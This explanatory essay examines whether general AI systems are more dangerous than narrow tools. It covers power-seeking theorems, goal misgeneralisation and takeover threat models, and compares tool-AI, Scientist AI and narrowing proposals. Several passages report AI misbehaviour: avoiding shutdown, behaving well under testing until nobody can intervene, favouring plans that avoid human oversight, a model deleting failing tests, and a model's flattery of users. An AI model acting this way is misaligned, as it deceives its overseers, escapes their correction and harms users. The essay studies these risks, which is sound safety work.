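Here s is the current state, and R is a reward function, which gives every state a number. The discount rate, γ, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. V* is the largest total of discounted rewards the agent could collect from s onwards, and 𝔼 averages over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the fact that it is already in s, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. A player stuck with the candy has a power of 1/2, the average of one random value, while a player who has waited has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such values.

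The main result doesn't depend on random values. It applies to any reward function and compares the versions made by shuffling the same rewards among the states. Suppose one action leads to a set of options that contains a copy of everything another action leads to. Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the environment, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. In the game, there are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to the three endings. Candy is the best ending in two of them, and waiting leads to the best ending in the other four.

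An agent that is switched off can never leave that state, while one that stays on can usually still reach many others. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, examine a small environment in which shutdown is one of four states where the agent could stay forever. They show that avoiding shutdown is the best long-run policy for at least three-quarters of the shuffled versions of any reward function.

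The original proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see all of it, and that the agent behaves optimally. None of this is true of a language model with a browser. Turner and Tadepalli dropped these assumptions and found that the result depends on whether a decision-making process is "retargetable", which roughly means that changing a setting, such as its goal, can redirect it towards different outcomes. Seeking power isn't always the best choice. On TurnTrout, Turner gives an example in which about 91% of goals favour the path with fewer options, partly because the agent cares little about the future.

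The theorem's implications for real systems are much less clear. It counts shuffled goals, but nobody builds AI systems by shuffling goals. Thorstad imagines a person who assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more shuffled versions that favour crime, but none of this makes the actual person more likely to commit a crime. Turner and colleagues accept part of this point, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power in their sense takes power away from anyone else.

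In another objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent does something like count sheep. By the theorem's method of counting states, most goals would then favour going there and staying. If agents would really do that, the danger is easy to fix. But a clever agent might see that all the sheep-counting states amount to the same thing, in which case the number of states was never much evidence about shutdown.

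Turner's view has also changed. The paper treats reward as what a trained agent pursues. Turner now considers this a serious mistake, because reward in training is only a signal that adjusts the agent's internal workings. In a later post on TurnTrout, Turner calls optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. Turner still finds the later theorems informative about decision-makers that care about outcomes, such as how many diamonds or paperclips exist.

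Tarsney proves a more general version, which doesn't assume that goals are rewards added up over time. With some idealisation, survival doesn't shrink an agent's options, because the agent can still get whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing. Free information doesn't shrink them either, because the agent can ignore it.

But we can't always rank an agent's options by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. An agent can either rule one out and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should rule it out. An agent that values only one outcome should raise its chance, since 1/2 is better than 1/3. Someone who doesn't know the agent's goal can't predict which option it will choose.

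An agent with near-absolute power could bring about almost any outcome, so it could satisfy almost any goal. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of AI systems that have a good chance of getting that much power. It may reveal relatively little about systems in environments with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful system can't control everything.

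### What training leaves open

Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding or penalising its behaviour and adjusting its internal numbers until the behaviour looks right, rather than by writing a goal into it. Several different goals can fit the same behaviour, which is how the CoinRun agent learned to go right instead of getting the coin. MIRI compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured only traits that helped pass on genes, but it produced people who like sweet and fatty food, a preference that was a reasonable guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

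Human error can make this worse. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* points out that the people who train an AI system will sometimes be misinformed or confused. They will then penalise some accurate answers and reward some behaviour that deceives them into thinking things are going well, so the system can learn this behaviour without anyone intending it.

Breadth might help here, because a broad model is better at interpreting what people mean. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that, when told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone alive tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad gave the same instruction to GPT-4o, a now outdated OpenAI model, and it listed sensible strategies. Asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it answered no, because the aim was to save lives without causing unnecessary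 harm. Thorstad adds that many examples of goal misgeneralisation involve very simple systems. One is an agent that collects keys and ignores the chests they open, a mistake that any current language model could explain.

MIRI replies that a system can answer an ethics test as its developers would like without having human values, just as a con artist can understand a victim's wishes without sharing them. Thorstad's experiment can't distinguish a model with good values from one with a reason to look good, since both would give the same answer. A commenter in the debate about *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong gives a more everyday example, in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet deleted tests that its code had failed instead of rewriting the code, even though it could presumably have explained what the tests were for.

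Thorstad's objection still seriously weakens one version of the argument. A system that understands what people mean is unlikely to give everyone tumours by taking an instruction too literally, and MIRI agrees that this isn't the main danger. MIRI thinks developers are far from being able to give a superintelligent system any particular goal, even a badly worded one. The remaining worry is that training produces some other goal, which the system pursues even though it understands that nobody wanted it to. That understanding may still make the problem easier to solve, since developers can hardly train a system to care about honesty if it has no concept of honesty.

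### Many routes through an open world

Nobody can list every way a capable agent might get hold of money, computers or influence, for the same reason that nobody can list every situation a robotaxi will meet. Suppose there are 100 ways and safeguards have a 99% chance of blocking each one. If those chances are independent, the chance of blocking all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. MIRI makes a similar point about superintelligent systems, which could prepare many takeover attempts at once and would need only one to work. Real safeguards aren't independent, however. Unplugging a network cable blocks many ways at once, and one flaw in the monitoring software could open many.

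*Instrumental Convergence*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such a system would prefer plans in which little can go wrong, such as quick plans and plans that depend on few decisions by other agents. Human oversight adds a decision by someone else, so the system would favor a plan that avoids oversight, all else being equal.

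An open world is also a problem when the system's task seems harmless. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* considers AI that does original science. Such a system would do the equivalent of years of human work, with many opportunities to take an irreversible, catastrophic action, and nobody could account for all the unknown unknowns it would encounter. Dietterich's unknown unknowns, which make narrow systems fail, also keep people from knowing what to forbid a general system to do.

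Other people, companies and AI systems can also resist. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad cites, argues that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. A system is also limited by the access it has. MIRI grants that a superintelligent system buried deep underground with no network connection or human contact would be harmless, but says that it would also be useless. People build AI to affect the world, so they give it access.

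That reply ignores the options between complete isolation and unrestricted internet access. For example, an AI financial adviser that needs a person to approve its trades is still useful. But each approval takes time, and a company whose competitors have stopped requiring approval will be tempted to do the same.

### Failures that try to stay hidden

An agent with strategic awareness and a conflicting goal would work against the people who wanted to stop it. Carlsmith sees this as the most important difference between power-seeking and ordinary malfunctions. Nuclear contamination, he points out, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A system that doesn't seek power may do a lot of harm, but no more than its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people intervene.

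Such an agent would also have reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. MIRI considers this strategy obvious enough that even fairly unintelligent humans can manage it. Hiding increases expected harm because a larger share of failures goes uncorrected until it is too late, and seeking power increases it because each failure does more harm.

Hiding also makes a clean safety record less informative. The rule of three for crash-free trips works only if the test trips are like the later ones. A robotaxi can't decide to drive better during testing, but a system that knows when people are testing it could behave differently afterwards. MIRI compares this to judging whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

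Developers may get years of experience with weaker systems first, and could find hidden failures while they are still small. Much of the LessWrong debate about *The Problem* was about how much this would help. A defender of MIRI's position compared the situation to raising a dragon in a city. However slowly it grows, it will one day be strong enough to burn the city down, and its owners will have tested their methods only on a dragon that couldn't. A critic replied that a difference between testing and use isn't enough to predict failure, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. One commenter estimated that three years of roughly human-level AI before anything far more capable would make an AI takeover about three times less likely.

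The critic accepted that the comparison with a machine fails if AI systems are working against the people who test them, because the systems most likely to succeed are then also the best at hiding their intentions. So a lot depends on whether developers can prevent deception in weak systems, and whether the same methods still work on strong ones. Developers don't have this problem with Stockfish, because it has no concept of a test.

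### System safety and the curse of flexibility

Another argument against general systems comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt with the hazards of software-based systems for decades. This argument doesn't assume hidden goals, agency or superintelligence. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, to general-purpose AI. The paper responds to the *International AI Safety Report*, in which 96 experts concentrated on technical ways to reduce the risks of such systems.

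In Leveson's view, safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings, including the people who use the software and the procedures they follow. Engineers can measure the reliability of a single component, but reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying can still be safe because crews get live measurements and train for sudden changes. Face recognition can work perfectly and still do serious harm if someone uses it to marginalise a group.

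Nobody can claim a model is safe without saying what it is for. Suppose a hospital wants software to control how fast a pump delivers a drug. Engineers can start with the accident they want to prevent, an overdose, and work out which commands could cause it, what limits the pump should enforce and when a nurse should confirm the dose. The developer of a general-purpose model can't do this for the model as a whole, because it might be used to control pumps, mark essays or trade shares. Each use has different possible accidents and different people who could prevent them. This is why Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron.

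General-purpose software is also subject to a "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can design, but software has no such physical limit, so developers can keep adding functions. When something goes wrong, they often add another layer of software instead of rethinking the design, especially under commercial pressure. Human understanding then becomes the limit. According to Leveson, the most serious problems arise when no one knows what a program should do or avoid doing.

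Dobbe considers generative AI the clearest example of this curse. Its developers understand little of how the models work internally, and other companies build products on them, which further separates the programmers from the people who know the hospital or the power grid. Filters and further training may make a model more reliable, but they aren't enough to show that it is safe to use. For many safety-critical purposes, Dobbe recommends simpler models or other solutions that engineers can analyse.

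The point about context also applies to narrow models, which aren't safe in isolation either. When a hospital uses a general model for one task, it supplies the context the developer lacked, so engineers can analyse that use. The model's flexibility is harder to deal with, because restricting its use doesn't remove its other abilities. If its instructions failed or someone sent it a malicious message, it might do something else entirely, and the engineers couldn't rule out much by inspecting its workings.

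Safety engineers are therefore on both sides of the question. Koopman's story about the dog on a leash too thin to see and Dietterich's case for varied knowledge both suggest that a self-driving car needs to know about much more than driving. Dobbe and Leveson give reasons to think that each added ability makes software harder to keep safe. They could all be right about the same car, because a general model might help it understand what the dog is doing, but the engineers could no longer list everything the software might do.

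## Proposals to build powerful tools instead of general agents

A self-driving car has to understand how dogs behave, but it doesn't need an email account or plans beyond the end of the journey. Several researchers have therefore proposed keeping the useful abilities of advanced AI and removing whatever makes it dangerous, but they disagree about what that is. Some would remove agency, so that a system could know about almost everything but only answer questions. Others would limit autonomy by keeping people in charge of decisions, or limit breadth by building a separate system for each job. Most of these proposals are now called "tool AI", which obscures the differences between them.

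### A planner that doesn't act

LessWrong's *Tool AI* credits the term to Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. MIRI wanted to develop a theory of safe goals before anyone built a superintelligent agent. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that such an agent would still be a disaster, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the theory, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

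Karnofsky used Google Maps as his example of an alternative to agents. It scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, which the driver can follow, change or ignore. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Programmers could build a tool by leaving out the step that carries out the action, if they can separate that step from the calculation.

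This removes agency but keeps breadth. Karnofsky imagined a "tool-AGI", and thought it would be far safer than an equally intelligent agent because it would have no goal that deceiving its user could advance. It might still misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option highest. If it lacked data, it would suggest how to collect more. People could later relax the limit on its autonomy by letting it take some steps without their review, once experience showed that those steps worked as intended.

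Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, objected that displaying a plan is much harder than it sounds. A map can show a route, but Deep Blue's reason for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to verify that the protein will even fold as predicted. They could trust the answer or ask for one they can understand. To find one, the system would have to model its users and choose what to tell them according to some measure of success, and choosing that measure raises the problem of specifying a safe goal again.

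One of Yudkowsky's examples, from a LessWrong commenter, is a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the disease is gone, the cost is zero and the prediction was accurate. Scoring the system by the outcome instead of accuracy wouldn't fix this, because the system might then tell the patient something false that led to whatever it scored as a good result.

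This objection applies when plans are too complicated for a fixed display. It doesn't apply to Google Maps, since no part of the program picks its words for their effect on the driver. A tool therefore adds more safety when people can easily check its answers. A driver can compare a route with a map, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line, but nobody can check a twenty-year economic policy that way. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) imagines asking an AI to prevent human suffering and getting two plans, one of which is to kill everyone. Nobody would choose that plan if the tool described it plainly, but a summary might leave out the killing.

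Large language models don't follow Karnofsky's design, since they predict text instead of scoring a list of actions. Still, the original ChatGPT was closer to a tool than to an agent, which supports Karnofsky's view that broad competence doesn't require much agency. Yudkowsky better anticipated what people would do next. He pointed out that most software acts without asking. A car adjusts its own fuel mix, and a trading program places orders within microseconds, because getting human advice wouldn't be worth the trouble. Developers soon connected language models to software that carries out the models' suggestions.

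### Answers without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build AI that neither pursues goals nor takes actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One would generate theories that might explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. When several theories fit the data equally well, the system would consider all of them instead of confidently picking one. It could cover as many subjects as any chatbot, but it would estimate what is true without trying to please anyone or bring about any outcome.

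Bengio also proposes using the system as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was above a threshold. This would limit an agent's autonomy without removing its agency. The threshold would have to be very low. If it were one in 10,000, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day, each just below that risk, would cause harm about once every ten days. The estimates would also have to include kinds of harm that the system's theories may leave out, which is Dietterich's problem of unknown unknowns.

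Fortune (2026) reported in January that Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year because his latest research pointed to a technical solution to the biggest risks. LawZero, the non-profit he launched in June 2025 to pursue the idea, had just appointed a board and an advisory council, and its backers include the Gates Foundation. Bengio's judgement deserves some weight, and LawZero has made progress as an organisation, but neither shows how well a Scientist AI would work outside the laboratory.

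### Services, combinations and specialists

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. He objected to the assumption that a superintelligent system must be a single mind pursuing its own goals. The collection could be as broad as people liked without a single agent in charge of everything. One of the services would be developing new services, so the collection could keep growing without any one system rewriting itself. Each service could plan and act within its job, but would stop after delivering its result.

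Drexler didn't think his proposal would make agents harmless. In a later post, he wrote that the importance of concerns about them was "assumed, not debated". *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a comment that quotes this remark, argues that anyone who knew how to build well-behaved AI could probably use the same methods to build a badly behaved agent. Drexler's proposal describes a safer kind of system, but it doesn't stop other people from building dangerous agents.

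In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines AGI as the "triple intersection" of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and would forbid systems that combine all three, at least for now. *Engineering the future* (2025), a chapter of the same essay, gives examples of the systems that worry him least: an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable; a small language model, which is general but neither autonomous nor very capable; and AlphaGo, which is highly capable but narrow. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, so they need much more management. A highly capable robotaxi would be in this group, since it drives itself but can't do much else.

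Aguirre compares tools to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger, and doesn't say they are always safe. He wants people to make the important decisions, and any autonomous system to come with a guarantee, meaning a number for the chance of failure and a reason to believe that number. Ideally the reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. Engineers can already prove simple properties of fairly short programs, and he expects AI to make this possible for much longer ones.

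Proof is better suited to an off switch than to road safety, because engineers can define "the program halts after this command" exactly but can't write an exact definition of "nobody gets hurt" that covers every situation on a road. In 2012, Karnofsky quoted a LessWrong commenter with a similar worry, who noted that cryptographers have often proved a scheme secure and later found a mistake in the proof or in the definition of security it used. Aguirre himself answers "a clear...maybe" to the question of whether society could manage tool AI.

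The proposals so far either keep breadth or restrict it only in combination with something else. Goldfeder and colleagues want to restrict breadth itself, so that one system doesn't handle unrelated tasks, though their argument concerns performance more than safety. Spreading limited computing power over many unrelated tasks leaves less for each. Training on several tasks at once can also cause "negative transfer", in which improving at one task makes the system worse at another. They point to AlphaFold, which greatly improved predictions of protein shapes because its designers built everything around that problem.

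Goldfeder and colleagues support their case for specialisation with the "no free lunch" theorem, the result that no learning method is best for every possible problem. This support is weaker than it looks, because the theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, including ones where past data doesn't help predict the future. The problems people care about have a lot in common. They accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. They also count models that send each query to a specialised part of the network as evidence for specialisation. Such models may be specialised in how they are built, but the user still gets one system with all the skills.

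Their goal is also less narrow than the word "specialist" suggests. They want AI that can quickly learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and they measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. A limit on what a system can do now provides much less safety if the system can remove that limit by learning, for example if a protein specialist could become a hacking specialist within days.

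| Proposal | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool AI | carrying out plans | breadth and planning |
| Bengio's Scientist AI | goals and actions | breadth |
| Drexler's services | a single agent in charge | breadth of the whole collection, and agency within each job |
| Aguirre's tool AI | the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence | any one of these, or two with care |
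| Goldfeder and colleagues' specialists | breadth at any one time | agency, and the ability to learn new tasks |

### Would agents win anyway?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that most users will not accept the drawbacks of removing agency. They would rather have an AI that makes them money by trading shares than one that gives excellent advice about which share to buy for the next few microseconds. Tools that leave the last step to a person will therefore lose customers to agents that do everything.

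Speed makes this worse. If a person's checks take up a share *h* of the time a job requires, then even infinitely fast AI can't make the job go faster than

$$\text{maximum speed-up} = \frac{1}{h}$$

Better tools increase the temptation to turn them into agents, because as the software gets faster, human approval takes up a larger share of the total time. This is a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Suppose software takes nine minutes to prepare a trade and a person takes one minute to approve it. Skipping approval would save only 10% of the time. If the software becomes nine times as fast, the job takes two minutes, and skipping approval would halve that.

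Human checks may also become less useful. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which human players used chess programs to help choose their moves. At first the humans added a lot, but from around 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. The example shows that adding a person doesn't automatically make a system better. A person may remain useful for longer on a street or in a hospital, though, because chess is a closed world in which programs had become far better than people.

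Gwern's other argument is that agency makes systems more intelligent. A system that can choose its next example or run an experiment learns faster than one that has to accept whatever data it gets. For example, a medical trial that can stop once the answer is clear needs fewer patients than one with a fixed size. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions.

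The proof assumes that the agent can learn when not to act, which people worried about agents doubt. The rest of the argument uses "action" very broadly. Gwern counts a neural network's choice of which part of a photograph to examine, and a training program's choice of which examples to use next. These choices improve performance, but they don't let a system affect the outside world. A system could choose its own reading from a fixed library and still be unable to send an email. So the argument shows that some kinds of choice help learning, but not that a capable system needs freedom to act in the world. Experiments are the hard case, because a system that must act to learn can do harm while learning.

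Gwern identifies a more awkward problem for proposals to remove agency, which is that language models learn by predicting text, most of it written by people pursuing goals. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could imitate agents quite well although nobody had trained it to act. Developers can withhold the software that turns this imitation into action, but once they release the model for anyone to download, a user can write that software in an afternoon.

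The economic argument is harder to answer with better engineering. Karnofsky argued in 2012 that if people are likely to launch dangerous agents in a race for power, the remedy is security measures to stop them. Aguirre has since worked on changing the incentives. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* (2026), his essay series *A Better Path for AI* argues for purpose-built tools under human control, along with legal liability, limits on access and guardrails outside the model. The campaign's May 2026 announcement, reposted on a signatory's blog (Donline, 2026), proposes tying responsibility to autonomy so that the market favours controllable tools, applying stricter checks to riskier systems, and controlling computing power to prevent superintelligence.

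Liability could give companies a financial reason to pay for safety checks. If an unsupervised trade has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a £5 million loss to someone else, the expected damage is £5 per trade. A company liable for that damage would gain by spending £1 on a check that catches half of these failures, while a company that isn't liable would save money by skipping the check. Liability works when a court can trace the loss and the company can afford it, but it works badly for a disaster that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue, so preventing such disasters has to rely on limits on computing power.

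Tool AI has many supporters, though perhaps fewer want it permanently. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, interviewed experts for a scenario about a future with powerful AI of limited agency, and nearly all preferred that future, at least for the near term. The experts weren't a random sample, and Aguirre was among the contributors. A commenter on the project reported that only one of 39 people who answered a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum had supported banning AI agents. A member of the project team replied that the experts had mostly seen tool AI as an interim solution that would give society time to prepare for AGI. A temporary arrangement needs to resist commercial pressure for years rather than forever, but Gwern's arithmetic suggests that the pressure will grow throughout.

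### Making a strong system narrow

Limiting breadth avoids some of these problems, since nobody can turn a chess engine into a general agent by adding a few lines of code. But it would be of little use if the best system for every job were a general one. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) notes that this is roughly the current situation, as the best models for mathematics and coding can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. The paper examines whether developers can train a strong narrow model from scratch, and whether they can extract one from a general model.

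The training experiment uses an artificial task with nested skills. Each example is a string of 68 ones and zeros. The first four digits are switches, and each switch refers to its own set of four positions among the other 64 digits. The network must learn which positions these are. If only one switch is on, the network must determine whether its set contains an odd or even number of ones, which gives four simple skills. If all four switches are on, the network must do the same for all 16 digits together, which is the hard skill.

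The hard skill is very difficult to learn directly because there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose 4. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than guessing, because the missing digit is equally likely to be a one or a zero, and a one changes the answer. But a network that has already learned the four simple skills only has to combine their four answers.

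Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the simple and hard examples, only a fifth of which were hard. Within two billion examples, 27 of the networks learned the hard skill, most of them in fewer than 200 million. Another 40 networks saw only hard examples, and none learned the skill despite much more direct practice. The difference is too large to be luck, because 0 out of 40 is compatible with a true success rate of at most about 7% at 95% confidence, while the first group's rate was 68%.

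The networks in that comparison had two hidden layers of artificial neurons between the input and the output. With only one hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the hard skill from the mixture, and they took much longer. This fits the explanation that the first layer works out the four simple answers and the second combines them. Training on a broad mixture of examples may help because learning simple skills first makes harder ones easier to learn.

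If real skills are nested like this, a company that wants a system to do one difficult job may have to train it on many other things first. The experiment shows that broad training can be necessary for learning a narrow skill, but not how often it is. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say it isn't clear whether real tasks show such strong effects. In many areas, developers can train a good specialist on data from that area alone. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't have to learn from a huge collection of text.

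If breadth is necessary during training, developers could remove it afterwards. Michaud and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned two families of skills. They removed ("pruned") the neurons that mattered least to the family they wanted to keep, hoping to eliminate the other. Usually the unwanted skills didn't disappear completely. Even after as much pruning as the wanted skills could survive, a little extra training often brought back part of the unwanted ones. The same neurons contributed to both families, to a degree that depended on each network's random starting values. In some networks, pruning did remove the unwanted skills for good.

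A different method worked much better. Before pruning, the researchers trained the network further on the wanted skill while penalising it for using neurons at all. The training minimised

$$\text{error on the wanted skill} + \lambda \sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i \in g}\theta_i^2}$$

Each *g* is one neuron, the θs are the strengths of its connections, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Because of the square root, the penalty pushes on a weak neuron as hard as on a strong one. The connections of a neuron that contributes nothing to the wanted skill therefore shrink almost to zero, while those of a useful neuron remain because losing them would increase the error. The researchers couldn't recover the unwanted skill from the treated network at any level of pruning.

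They then tried more realistic cases. They pruned a network that recognised all ten handwritten digits to one that only had to handle the even ones, and a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to one that only had to predict Python code. In both cases, pruning a general model and briefly retraining it was more efficient than training a small model from scratch. It also beat distillation, in which a small model learns to copy a large one's outputs. Starting from a general model therefore looks like the better way to build a specialist efficiently.

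Michaud and colleagues didn't test what the pruned digit and language models could still do outside their intended tasks, which they list as a limitation, so it's unclear whether these models are safe specialists. Discouragingly, after some retraining, removing random parts of the language model worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. If Python had its own neurons, choosing carefully which parts to remove should have helped. A better pruning method might still find a division that this one missed, but for now, pruning a model doesn't necessarily make it narrow.

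The researchers end by asking whether intelligence is a large collection of separate skills or one unified method of thinking. If a general model is a collection of skills, someone should in principle be able to extract the ones they need. If its abilities come from one method, a specialist as strong as the general model might need most of that model. Their experiments don't settle the question. The entangled skills are some evidence against easy separation, but the success of the penalty shows that two skills can share neurons and still be distinct.

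### Leaving knowledge out

Developers can also avoid teaching a model the unwanted skill. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with about seven billion parameters after filtering out text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, but the filtered models relearned far less of it than models given safety training after their initial training. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training and did not noticeably worsen the models' unrelated abilities.

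Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered a whole domain out of models' training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one. Removing individual words and word fragments did less damage to other abilities than removing entire documents. Filtering also worked better as models grew. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. This is encouraging because safeguards matter most for the largest models.

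Nested skills were not a serious problem in either experiment. They would be more likely to cause trouble if the filter removed something that other skills depend on. Dropping a few specialised topics in virology is probably much safer for a model's general competence than dropping all of chemistry, which a developer might want to do for a system that only writes software. Developers would need experiments in each domain to find out how much they can cut before the remaining skills suffer.

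The bigger difficulty is keeping the knowledge out once people start using the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A capable model that has never read about a pathogen can therefore learn about it once it has a browser, so filtering protects best when the system's access to outside information is also limited. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) applies the same idea to policy, and its approach would face the same difficulty wherever a system can look things up.

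Filtering also makes a model less broad, but not narrow. A language model trained without text about pathogens can still write code, impersonate a bank and plan a journey. Developers can filter only for hazards they have thought of, and they can't easily filter out agency, because people pursuing goals appear in novels, emails and software manuals.

### Narrow parts, general whole

Even if every system stayed narrow, people would connect them, and most of the proposals depend on this. Drexler's services are meant to cover every job together, Goldfeder and colleagues want to combine specialists into larger systems where necessary, and Aguirre imagines composite systems in which no single component comes close to AGI. Aguirre acknowledges that the composite would be both highly general and highly capable, but he thinks people could still control it because they could monitor what passes between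 the components.

That is an advantage over one large network, because a company that runs separate services for searching, writing code and making payments can read the messages between them, give each only the access it needs, and switch off payments without losing search. Michaud and colleagues' results suggest that the same would be hard inside a single model, where skills may share neurons and nobody can find the one to switch off.

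*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of many systems that aren't AGI on their own but coordinate to do what none of them could do alone. Safety researchers could miss it because they mostly test and align individual systems. Nobody would have to design the patchwork. Companies would only have to offer services that can find, instruct and pay one another.

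Testing each service separately doesn't show how the services will behave together. Twenty services can form 190 pairs and more than a million groups, even before counting the different orders in which they might exchange messages. One narrow service's brittleness can also affect the services that rely on its output. The insect classifier that labels a leaf as a mayfly does little harm in a laboratory, but another service might use its counts to declare a stream healthy, and a third might then approve a factory upstream. The original mistake would affect each later decision even though every service worked as designed.

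If ordinary software coordinates the services by calling them in a fixed order, engineers can analyse the software, and the composite can do only what they planned. To handle requests nobody planned for, a composite needs a coordinator that can interpret them, divide them into jobs and recover when a job fails. The obvious candidate is a general language model running in a loop, which is the kind of agent the tools were supposed to replace.

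Tomašev and colleagues suggest letting such systems trade with one another inside controlled markets, with limited connections to the outside economy, records that auditors can inspect, and reputations that agents would lose by behaving badly. This would give somebody a view of the whole system, which no one has in an open network. When the search service belongs to one company, the payment service to a bank and the coordinator to a customer, each owner can inspect its own part, but no one is responsible for watching what the parts do together.

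## The view that breadth is the wrong thing to measure

On one view, a system's breadth tells us little about how dangerous it is. On this view, the danger depends on what field the system works in, whether it has agency, what it can affect and who can use it. For example, an insect classifier that mistakes a leaf for a mayfly is harmless until someone relies on its count to approve a factory. By these four criteria, a narrow system can look alarming and a general one fairly safe.

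*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, argues that an expert who wanted to develop a biological weapon wouldn't need AGI, only a model with powerful biological capabilities. It predicts that if AI progress stays as uneven as it has been, the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else".

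Suppose we score two systems from 0 to 100 in each of 100 fields, and that a score above 95 in one particular field is enough to do great harm. One system scores 60 in everything, and the other scores 99 in the dangerous field and 5 in all the rest. The first averages 60 and the second about 6, but only the second is dangerous. A measure that adds up performance over many tasks, like Legg and Hutter's, would therefore put the two in the wrong order if we used it to rank them by danger.

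Some of Transformer's examples aren't narrow systems, though. The article mentions GPT-4o, whose flattery of its users may have played a part in several suicides, but GPT-4o could also write code and plan a holiday. This example shows that a system can do harm without being AGI, but not that a system competent at only one task can. The article also accepts that the risk of losing control of AI depends on AGI.

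### A design tool with no goals

ESM3 is a model that designs proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest and stops. It doesn't plan, and it can't send an email, so the argument about instrumental convergence gives us no reason to worry about it. But a person with a harmful goal could still use a tool like it.

Experts disagree about how much such tools add to the danger. Halstead suggested in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2024) that they may pose greater risks than chatbots. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* called the evidence that AI could help people develop biological weapons "limited and contested". NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* found that purpose-built tools still outperformed large foundation models on specific biological tasks. This supports Transformer's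 point that the most capable system in a field needn't be general. But the scan also found that biological foundation models struggled with cases unlike their training data. Such brittleness is less dangerous in a design tool than in a robotaxi, because a bad design usually produces a protein that doesn't work.

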